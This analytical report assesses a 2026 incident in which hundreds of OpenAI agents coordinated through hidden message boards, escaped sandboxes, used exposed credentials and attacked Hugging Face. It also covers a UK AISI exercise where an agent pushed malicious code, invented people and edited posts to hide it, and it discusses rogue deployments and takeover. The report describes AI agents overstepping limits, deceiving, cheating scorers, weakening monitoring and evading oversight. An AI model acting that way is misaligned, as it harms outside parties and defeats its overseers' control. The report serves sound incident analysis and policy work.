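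The last limit was that the researchers delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but it missed a large amount of data when preparing one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers also found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers noticed no outright lies in the model's work, but they were not confident that they would have noticed them.

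Three people could not have read this material in six days, so they had to use AI for some of the work. Using a model that had taken part in the attack was a weaker choice because it created a conflict of interest. An openly downloadable model from another developer, running on OpenAI's own computers, would have avoided that conflict without sending confidential transcripts to a competitor, though it might have made more mistakes.

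### Was it independent?

Critics thought the inquiry was not independent, and argued that no other industry would call it that. OpenAI had chosen the period, the records and most of the boundaries, could edit the result, and could decline to invite the same people next time. The critics said OpenAI was taking credit for outside scrutiny while avoiding most of it. Some thought the researchers should have withdrawn when they learned they could not see how the agents had first begun to coordinate. Another suggestion was to copy the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, which can compel companies to hand over evidence and writes its own conclusions.

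The researchers conceded part of this in a footnote. They knew that a report too uncomfortable for OpenAI might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. They also said that OpenAI had answered their questions openly and supplied more data on request, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent.

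If "independent" means free of the company's control, the critics are right to object to the word. The footnote openly confirms that the pressure they described had some effect. Readers can't tell how large the effect was, because the earlier drafts are not public.

The free credits worry me less than METR's dependence on access. The researchers spent the credits on this inquiry, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But METR can't do much of its work unless AI companies give it access, and donations can't replace that access. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. OpenAI was evidently still willing to admit them after the August report, and METR was still willing to publish bad news. OpenAI may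 also have let them back in because the August report was gentle enough.

Withdrawing would have been a mistake, because it would have left the public with only OpenAI's account and without the evidence that many agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. A limited inquiry is useful as long as the investigators state its limits and readers don't treat it as answering questions it didn't cover.

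### Which findings survive

An assessor can sort the findings by how OpenAI's influence would have affected them. That influence would tend to soften or remove embarrassing material, so the embarrassing findings that remain are the most secure. About 700 agents attacked another company, and many wrote that this was outside their task. The researchers searched every transcript for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. OpenAI had no obvious reason to want any of this in the report, and the tracing test supports the reported scale of the activity.

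How skilfully the agents coordinated is less certain. A vendor may not object to its models seeming formidable, and Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI that did the reading may have exaggerated how impressive and well organised the agents were.

The reassuring findings are the weakest. The researchers found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks, but that finding depended on AI scans that had already missed things. An early scan for deception missed the falsified entries entirely, and the later scan that found them in 96 transcripts missed at least one other case.

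Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that some agent seriously deceived OpenAI's staff. If a scan would catch such deception 95% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If the scan would catch it only 60% of the time, the chance falls to about 15%. These figures are invented, but they show why a report that a scan found nothing should include an estimate of how likely the scan was to catch the deception.

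Everything outside the agreed scope remains as uncertain as before, including the message boards that agents used in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the adequacy of the company's repairs. OpenAI drew on the work of Wijk and colleagues when writing its technical report, but that doesn't mean they vouch for the report. They did not see it before publication and did not check its claims.

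### When the evidence stays secret

At OpenAI, outsiders read the records and published part of what they found. A confirmation announced on December 5, 2026 included no public evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose.

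Three days earlier, US agencies had announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses methods meant to withstand a future quantum computer. The two messages are compatible if the weaknesses are hard to exploit, or if sensitive data must stay secret for many years, but an outsider can't tell which applies.

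Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then confirmed the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it "new" and "valid", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He did not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about who had made it to the NSA.

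This looks like one story passing from the companies to Washington and from Washington to London. If it concerned an event, such as a break-in, the third telling would add very little. But a competent mathematician can completely confirm a mathematical result by reading the argument, even if the argument came from the company that benefits from it. So it matters whether the NCSC's own experts checked the work. The word "valid" suggests that somebody did, but Whitehouse is not reported to have said who.

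His confirmation is still good evidence that the weaknesses exist, because the NCSC has a reputation to lose and other governments could eventually expose a false claim. It is much weaker evidence of how severe they are, and it doesn't establish how much of the discovery was the AI's work. The companies' wording, that researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", doesn't establish that either.

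The officials had an interest as well, because the NCSC already wanted organisations to move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030. Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that its deadlines "aren't optional", but he did not bring them forward, which fits his statement that there was no immediate threat. The companies had expected to move their own systems several years from now, but have changed their target to the first half of 2027. Moving that early is expensive, so it is better evidence of their concern than the wording of a press release.

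*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on December 3 that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Their advice to stay calm was sensible, but it has little bearing on whether the discovery is serious, because outsiders who had not seen the work would have had no evidence even if it were.

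Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named the targets: HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains how outsiders can check such claims. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the method, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check because it only makes an attack faster. A computer can verify a formal proof of it, but experts still have to check that the proof is about the right statement.

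July's findings were safe to publish because none affected systems in use, but the December findings do concern cryptography in use, which is a good reason for secrecy. The day before the companies spoke, Soghoian (2026) argued in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government should brief outside cryptographers and let them talk, and that the civilian standards agency, NIST, should speak for it instead of the NSA. A few respected academics could say how serious the weaknesses were without explaining how to exploit them. They would have less at stake in the answer than the NSA or the companies, though each briefing increases the risk of a leak.

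On the Admiralty scale, the claim that the weaknesses exist deserves a B2. The 2 would become a 1 if the NCSC said its own mathematicians had verified the work. Any claim about how severe the weaknesses are gets a 6 for now, because the facts needed to judge it are secret.

### A scale of independence

Checks on a vendor's account can be placed on a scale of five levels:

| Level | What supports the claim | Example |
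|---|---|---|
| 1. Vendor's word | Only the company has the evidence | OpenAI's account of the warnings before July 7 |
| 2. Outside endorsement | A competent body vouches for the claim but shows no evidence | The NCSC on the cryptographic weaknesses |
| 3. Matching records | Someone else's separate records agree on specific details | The credentials that OpenAI and Hugging Face compared on July 20 |
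| 4. Supervised inspection | Outsiders read the company's raw records, but it sets the scope and can redact | The METR and Redwood inquiry |
| 5. Full outside access | Investigators choose the questions, get the records, models, staff and training data, and publish freely | METR's proposal comes close |

Each claim has its own level, so one incident can contain claims at several levels. In the Hugging Face case, the attacker's identity is at level 3, the agents' motives are at level 4, and the events of May are at level 1. Some claims don't need a level. For example, it doesn't matter who published a piece of code if anyone can run it and watch it recover a key.

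A higher level means that the vendor had less control over the check, not that the claim is more certain. The July 20 match is stronger evidence of who attacked Hugging Face than the inquiry's reading of the transcripts is of the motive, because motives have to be interpreted. An assessor should therefore record the level next to the Admiralty grade, as a separate rating.

An event's level can also change. California has subpoenaed OpenAI, which lets the state decide which documents to demand. If the state publishes what it receives about the warnings in May and June, those events could move from level 1 to level 4 or higher without OpenAI's consent.

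## Deciding whether a true incident foretells something worse

A real incident caused by an AI can still be a poor guide to the future. The developer may fix the fault the same week, or the testers may have created conditions that no customer will. After establishing the facts, an assessor still has to decide whether they give good reason to expect a larger harm of the same kind.

### Six tests

| Test | Why it matters | How an incident fails it |
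|---|---|---|
| Did the AI choose the harmful step? | If a person chose it, the incident is a warning about misuse, which calls for different precautions | People picked the targets, as in the espionage campaign that used Claude |
| Would it happen under ordinary conditions? | Customers run AI systems far more often than testers do | The behavior disappears when the usual safeguards are on |
| Does it recur across models and companies? | One developer can fix a quirk of one model | Other developers look for the behavior and don't find it |
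| Would greater capability make it worse? | The next models will be more capable | The AI made a mistake that a better model would avoid, such as misidentifying a ship's cargo |
| Which barriers held, and by how much? | Luck that prevented harm once may run out | The first barrier stopped the AI, and several independent ones stood behind it |
| Did anyone predict it specifically beforehand? | A theory that gets a risky forecast right deserves more trust about what comes next | The forecast was so vague that almost any incident would have fitted it |

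An assessor should weigh the tests rather than count how many an incident passes. An incident that fails a test is often still a warning, but a narrower one. For example, a campaign directed by people is a warning of more such campaigns. The tests for ordinary conditions and greater capability usually deserve the most weight, because they concern the settings and systems in which a larger harm would occur. The test for prediction deserves the least, because an incident can foretell something worse even if nobody predicted it.

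### What the agents chose

The Hugging Face intrusion passes the test of choice because nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target. Wijk and colleagues tentatively trace the search for Hugging Face credentials to the agent that started the main message board. On July 9, that agent noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset of earlier attempts at a similar hacking test, and it asked the other agents whether any of them had a way in. The next day, one of them found working credentials.

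Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One justified carrying on with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". A developer can correct a misunderstanding by explaining an agent's limits better, but that may not stop an agent that states a limit and then crosses it.

The agents that joined later had less to decide, because others were already assigning them work. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and a researcher told Wijk and colleagues that this might explain why agents followed orders from strangers on a message board. If so, the training contributed to the size of the attack, but the agents themselves decided to attack.

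### The signals of May and June

The behavior began during a spreadsheet task, not a hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, on May 8 an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to break into the internal service that supplied software packages, to reach the internet through it. The attempt failed but left a file on the service.

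Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have a copy and left a note on the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On May 13, other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. The same day, an agent looking for the protein file searched Hugging Face using a credential that one of its users had accidentally exposed.

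By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the package service, partly by using information from the message board. Others, working on an unrelated task, used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up an internet traffic relay there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. Still, anyone who had seen all these records at the end of May would have known that agents with blocked tasks were passing notes, escaping their sandboxes and using other people's Hugging Face accounts. The agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face's own systems or organised themselves in hundreds.

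In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test gained administrator control of the package service. Staff followed up on the June 27 alert and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but they let the run continue. The agents kept control for another week, until their traffic overwhelmed the service on July 4.

OpenAI then repaired the flaws it had found, switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the old messages, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names. OpenAI notes that it had trained these agents while the earlier board existed. The repairs had closed some routes, but the agents still tended to look for others. This recurrence is the best evidence that the July intrusion was part of a pattern.

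The June decision looks worse in hindsight than it would have at the time. A security tool monitoring a hacking test will raise many hacking alerts, and the staff on call may not have known about the notes in May. But they did know that agents were communicating and moving through the network, neither of which the test required.

### Would it happen under ordinary conditions?

The strongest evidence against the importance of the intrusion is the conditions under which it happened. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and put the models in a weak sandbox. It also let some agents reason for much longer than its products allow, and found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

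The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never answered correctly made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If those figures are right, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

The test's designers put the share of impossible tasks higher, at 30–40%. That would make between 269 and 359 tasks impossible to solve as intended, yet models have answered all but 198 correctly at least once. Either the designers' estimate is too high, or models answered between 71 and 161 tasks by a route the designers hadn't intended. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent got its answer.

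But impossible tasks also occur outside laboratories. Anyone who gives an agent a spreadsheet with dead links has set one, as OpenAI did by accident in May. OpenAI admits that it can't make sure every problem has an intended solution at the scale of its training, and customers are unlikely to be more careful.

OpenAI's best reply is an experiment that used the standing instructions and surrounding software from its coding product. Attempts to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of the earlier rate. OpenAI also found that the product's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Both results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in them. A hundredfold reduction can also still leave many cases when a product is heavily used. If, for illustration, agents strayed in one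 task in 50 during a test and one in 5,000 in the product, a million comparable tasks in the product would produce 200 cases.

A later disclosure suggests that smaller versions of the problem arise in routine work. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

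So the intrusion only partly passes this test. Hundreds of agents are unlikely to mount a joint attack from inside a customer's product while its safeguards are on. It is much more likely that a single agent will overstep its limits when its task is blocked, and the ordinary tasks from May are better evidence of that than the attack is.

### Has it happened elsewhere?

METR had collected 44 incidents before the July intrusion. The Decoder reported that METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered agents that deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of sandboxes or making up results. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the incidents came from developers' public documents, the companies' private reports and METR's own tests. METR concluded that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits on hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios,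 it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

Anthropic has had similar cases. METR pointed to incidents in which Anthropic's agents escaped sandboxes to cheat, and soon after OpenAI's July statement, Anthropic disclosed three tests in which a model had reached the internet and hacked an outside party. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Anthropic's alignment team lead, Ethan Perez, wrote that "no lab has a robust solution" and that the right response was to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to Anthropic. This admission supports the case Perez was also making for slower development across the industry, but it reflects badly on his employer too.

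The most informative parallel is a hacking exercise described in *Incident Report* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations on the internet, for a total of 19 actions by AISI's count. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

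AISI gave the number of runs for the two models involved, so an assessor can work out rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The table makes the differences look larger than they are. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them, so the nine runs with Mythos 5 were not independent. The zero for the other five models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they had only about nine runs each on average, and a model that misbehaves in a tenth of its runs has a 39% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine.

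OpenAI's technical report calls the July attack an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages from other agents. AISI's exercise makes this combination look less rare. Some of its tasks were misconfigured so that they seemed impossible, the agent persisted, and agents left messages for one another. This happened from July 25 to 28, less than two weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended, at another organisation and mainly with another company's model. AISI also found that misconfigured tasks did not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still targeted outsiders.

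AISI's test conditions were also permissive. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and deliberately allowed internet access. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted, in an article that also mentioned suspicions of a stunt, that AISI had not told the agents what they mustn't do online. AISI's announcement is unlikely to be a stunt, since AISI has no model to sell and had to admit that its own monitoring was inadequate. Its incident shows that the behavior recurs under similar test conditions, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

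### Why the counts depend on who is looking

The number of incidents a company publishes is roughly the number that happened, multiplied by the share it noticed and the share of those it disclosed. Suppose one company has 40 incidents, notices half of them and publishes 80% of those, so the public learns of 16. A second company has 200 incidents, notices 10% of them and publishes 10% of those, so the public learns of two. Ranking the companies by published incidents would make the second look safer, even though it had five times as many incidents.

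OpenAI disclosed more incidents as it investigated further. In late July, it said it had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack (Fortune, 2026). By mid-October, it had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, according to a later Fortune article. This doesn't contradict the July statement, which covered only incidents as bad as the attack. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, and an OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The total therefore rose mostly because OpenAI found and disclosed old cases, so the increase is poor evidence that its agents were behaving worse in October.

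Public attention can have the same effect. The Loss of Control Observatory, which gathers complaints about AI from the social network X, found more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to a summary in the newsletter AInauten. Agents may have behaved worse in July, but the Hugging Face story also broke that month, and people who had just read about rogue agents were probably more inclined to report one.

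METR's 44 incidents have a similar limitation, because nobody knows how many runs they came from. The number would be alarming if there were a thousand runs, but if there were a billion, it might mostly show that METR is good at finding incidents. The incidents are still evidence against the claim that they never happen, or happen at only one company. Someone would have to run the same tasks with successive models and publish every result, including the uneventful ones, to find out whether incidents are becoming more common.

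### Would greater capability make it worse?

A more capable agent might never have attacked Hugging Face. The July agents already had a way to work out the answers, and they attacked partly because they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts. An agent with better judgment might have submitted the answers and stopped, leaving OpenAI with an inflated test score and cheating it hadn't detected.

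Greater capability is a concern even though it might have prevented the attack, because a more capable agent's cheating is harder to notice. METR's May assessment found that agents were noticeably weaker at stealth and at anticipating opponents than at engineering. Those weaknesses helped investigators in July, because the agents generated heavy traffic and wrote down their plans. Better models are likely to lose some of these weaknesses. They will also solve more of the hard tasks honestly, which gives them less reason to cheat, but that reason will remain when a task is impossible.

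Events at OpenAI after the attack offer a rough comparison. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that the later agents also appeared to have replaced the program an agent had to break into with an easier one, which the earlier agents had tried and failed to do. She was relying on OpenAI's report, not on transcripts she had read.

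The later agents had the earlier ones' notes, so nobody can say how much of their success came from a better model. This matters less for a forecast than it seems, because agents that can build on what earlier agents left behind can get further even when the models stay the same.

### Which barriers held?

Several barriers did hold. The agents got into an application belonging to one of Modal's customers, but not into Modal's own systems. At Hugging Face, they proposed a change to one of the company's private code repositories, but the change never reached the software that users run. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent tried to read more of Hugging Face's stored secrets with a stolen credential, but the system blocked the attempt.

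Other harm failed to happen for reasons that nobody had planned. Before the break-in, an agent had planted a doctored program in OpenAI's package service under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. No barrier was involved, because any system that requested the trusted program could have received the doctored one. The largest group of attackers disappeared early on July 12 for reasons that the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face had a working barrier if an employee or a security control stopped them, but it was lucky if they only ran into a scheduled limit.

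The number of remaining barriers means little unless they fail independently. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, and one failure doesn't make the others more likely, all three will fail together only once in a thousand attempts. OpenAI's sandboxes were not independent, since many of them used the same package service and, until July, the same credential. Once agents controlled the service, the walls between sandboxes did little to keep the agents apart.

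In AISI's case the barriers were mostly people. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, though a busier one might have approved it, and a wary member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concluded that the margin was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance.

### Did anyone predict it?

METR came closest. In its May assessment, it concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It thought they could not yet hide a large one from an active investigation, but expected more robust ones to become much more plausible within months.

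Seven weeks later, agents were running their own programs on Hugging Face's servers. This fits METR's description fairly well from Hugging Face's point of view, though OpenAI had launched the agents. The attack ended much as METR would have expected, since Hugging Face shut the agents out once it was investigating. METR had non-public information from four AI companies, so it was partly describing things that had already begun to happen. That access makes the forecast less impressive, but it is a reason to take METR's next one seriously.

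Nobody seems to have predicted the cooperation among hundreds of agents. Cotra lists five things she had wrong when she joined the investigation, a week after OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, and that reports of agents leaving notes for one another might be garbled. Platformer reported that Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI risk, thought readers would have dismissed a fictional version of the events "as too on the nose". The intrusion supports the general theory that agents will cheat and overreach under pressure, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict what form this will take.

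### Apes, anecdotes and intentions

A year before these events, Summerfield and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at AISI, criticised this kind of evidence in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers don't share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In a famous anecdote from that period, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She might have invented a compound word or noticed some water and then a bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's apparent sentences copied or responded to his teachers' signs.

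Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in research on scheming: it relied too much on anecdotes, used too little theory, and readily attributed human traits to the system. An assessor can check each criticism against the evidence from 2026.

The complaint about anecdotes is somewhat weaker than it was. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and estimated how much was missing. AISI reported the runs in which nothing went wrong as well as the 10 in which something did. OpenAI compared the same test with and without its product's instructions, the sort of control the ape studies often lacked. But many of the most memorable stories about the July agents are still anecdotes. An AI picked them out of transcripts too long for anyone to read, and it may have favoured the impressive ones.

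Critics could also object to earlier studies because the researchers wrote the scenarios. This objection still applies to simulations such as Anthropic's, in which agents secretly changed code or helped users commit fraud. Anthropic is careful to call these "early warning signs" and not real-world incidents. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to the Hugging Face attack or AISI's exercise, because the testers were trying to measure hacking skill and did not expect the deception.

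The warning about human traits has held up best. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder quoted by Platformer, wrote of the July agents' "enlightened self-sacrifice". Some agents did risk their own runs to gather information for the others, for example by setting a trap that, after they had finished, would report how the scorer worked. The agents themselves used the word "sacrifice" in their messages. But many of the volunteers believed they had already lost, because they had seen an answer obtained by cheating and expected the scorer to disqualify them. One volunteer with plenty of working time left agreed after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that had first proposed the traps thought its own answer would probably pass, and it removed its trap minutes before submitting.

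This looks more like a calculation by agents with little chance of succeeding themselves than like heroism. That calculation can't explain everything, since agents often shared useful discoveries with no benefit to themselves. Training them to collaborate could have produced that habit without any feeling of loyalty. An assessor can leave the agents' motives open and record that some gave up what remained of their own chances to help the group. Whatever the reason, a group that behaves this way is harder to stop than the same number of agents working separately.

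The agents' written reasoning is better evidence of intention than a chimpanzee's signs, because it is often detailed and the agents usually acted on it. But it can still be misleading. AISI could not establish when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought it was in a fictional exercise. If the agent believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise, it deceived a real person without intending to, though the harm to the maintainer would have been the same.

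### Four readings of the same event

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took the intrusion as a reason to stop building smarter systems. Ajeya Cotra thought it was more than halfway to an AI takeover. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online attacks, drew familiar security lessons from it, and Marcus Hutchins thought it showed a company being reckless.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the attack felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing the distance covered since the typical cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. Her claim is easy to misquote as a probability of takeover above 50%. Her scale combined the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their unwanted goals were, and how much they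 deceived. This was her personal view, not METR's.

She expected that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be capable of keeping a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company, but she did not forecast a takeover by then. She gave no date for the rest of her scenario, in which the hidden agents would draw newer models into their group and weaken the company's monitoring. As staff handed over more work, the agents would come to control the company and the development of later systems, at a time when governments and armed forces might depend on them.

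The July evidence mainly concerns the beginning of this sequence. Agents cooperated on a large scale and interfered with their own records, and at OpenAI they gained administrator access to research systems. There is no evidence that they tried to control the company, and Cotra observes that they were not trying very hard to hide or to plan for the long term. Her halfway mark has no unit, so the second half could be much harder or much easier than the first. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Platformer quotes, pointed out that the public evidence doesn't rule out a surviving rogue deployment at OpenAI, though he doubted that one existed. OpenAI has since rebuilt the affected systems, but outsiders have not checked them.

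The decision of June 27 and the restart of the tests ten days later strongly support Hutchins's reading, but it doesn't fully account for AISI's experience. AISI kept its agents sealed off from its other systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, yet the agents still attacked outsiders. AISI had also given them open internet access, which it describes as common practice in such tests, and had no system designed to monitor them as they worked. The carelessness may therefore be a problem of the whole field more than of one company.

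The security lessons are sound as well. The SANS Institute, the training organisation behind the Storm Center, outlines how the agents moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached one with an internet connection, as human intruders often do. OpenAI accepts that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules" of security and that basic defences matter as much as ever. Better separation between systems and quicker responses to alerts would have prevented much of the damage.

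These three readings can all be true. Hutchins explains why the agents had the opportunity, SANS explains how to deny it to future agents, and Cotra examines what these agents tried to do with it. The readings conflict only if someone treats one of them as the whole explanation. Even if careless management and weak security made an incident possible, there can still be good reason to worry that agents are getting better organised.

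Soares's conclusion is compatible with the same facts, but it also depends on the claim that developers won't learn to control AI systems as fast as they make them more capable. The message board's return within days of a repair and Perez's admission both support that claim. The large improvement OpenAI got from its product's instructions counts against it. Someone can also accept the claim and prefer slowing AI development to stopping it, as nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies did in July when they asked the US government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

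The readings differ on whether ordinary repairs will be enough, and later tests could help settle this. If agents stop attacking outsiders once developers give them solvable tasks, separate their sandboxes and monitor them as they work, Hutchins and SANS will have identified most of the problem. If agents still look for ways around these precautions and get better at hiding it, the case for Cotra's alarm and Soares's remedy will be much stronger.

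## What officials should do before the facts are settled

Officials usually have to make decisions before they can finish an assessment. On July 17, 2026, the public knew that an automated agent had broken into Hugging Face but not whose agent it was. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed three more days to work that out. Waiting for such an answer is also a decision, and it carries risks because companies delete old records and the agent may still be running.

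### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that a warning is real, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real warning. Officials who act expect to lose (1 − *p*) × *F*, and officials who do nothing expect to lose *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

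If a missed warning is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, the figure used earlier.

*M* should include only the harm that the action in question would prevent, minus what the action costs even when the warning is real. A shutdown order that arrives after an agent has finished its attack prevents very little, so *M* can be small even when the damage is enormous. Each possible action therefore has its own threshold. The costs below are invented, but their order is realistic:

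| Action | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm prevented if the warning is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a company to keep its records | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Ask other developers to search their logs | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Halt a model for two weeks | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Pass a permanent law at once | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Keeping records takes some storage and staff time, but a deleted transcript can't be recovered. If the alarm turns out to be false, the records may also be the only way to show it. Halting a model interrupts every customer who depends on it, including hospitals and banks uninvolved in the incident. A law binds companies for years and is hard to repeal. Passing it this month rather than next spring prevents little extra harm, because it comes too late to prevent the incident that prompted it.

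Suppose that on July 17 officials had thought there was a 10% chance that the agent belonged to one of five large AI developers, with each equally likely at 2%. Based on the figures above, officials should have told all five to keep their records, but they should not have shut down any of the developers' models.

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but officials can often wait for better evidence. For the two-week halt, suppose the probability is 40%, which is above the threshold. Halting now has an expected loss of 0.6 × 30, or 18, and never halting has one of 0.4 × 70, or 28. But if inspectors can settle the question within a week, and only a tenth of the harm would occur in that week, waiting has an expected loss of 0.4 × 7, or 2.8. Waiting is better than halting now unless more than about 64% of the harm would occur in that week. So officials need to know how soon the harm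 could occur as well as how likely it is.

How sure officials need to be also depends on the action. To order a company to keep records, they need only believe that something may have happened. To halt a model, they need some confidence that the incident is a sign of worse to come, which they can judge using the six tests above. A law shouldn't depend on a single incident. For example, the case for requiring companies to report break-ins would be about as strong even if OpenAI changed its account of its agents' motives again.

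### Who has to report, and when

Most current rules require a report only once there is considerable confidence in the facts. One would expect a much lower threshold, because a short confidential report is one of the least burdensome things a government can ask for.

The European Union's AI Act has two sets of rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and in running critical infrastructure. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them, so companies need to check the date for their own kind of product. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. It has applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce it a year later. Article 55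 requires companies to report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who checks it |
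|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide them | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities, which can investigate |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Companies that provide them | A serious incident; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model |
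| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most computationally demanding ones | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, which must "review" it |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | An office within the state's financial regulator |

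None of these rules automatically triggers an outside check. The European authorities have the strongest powers, and under Article 73 a company must tell them before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. SB 53 requires much less. According to the copy of the statute on the legal site Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The state must review the report, but the section doesn't require it to inspect anything. The law firm O'Melveny notes that large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

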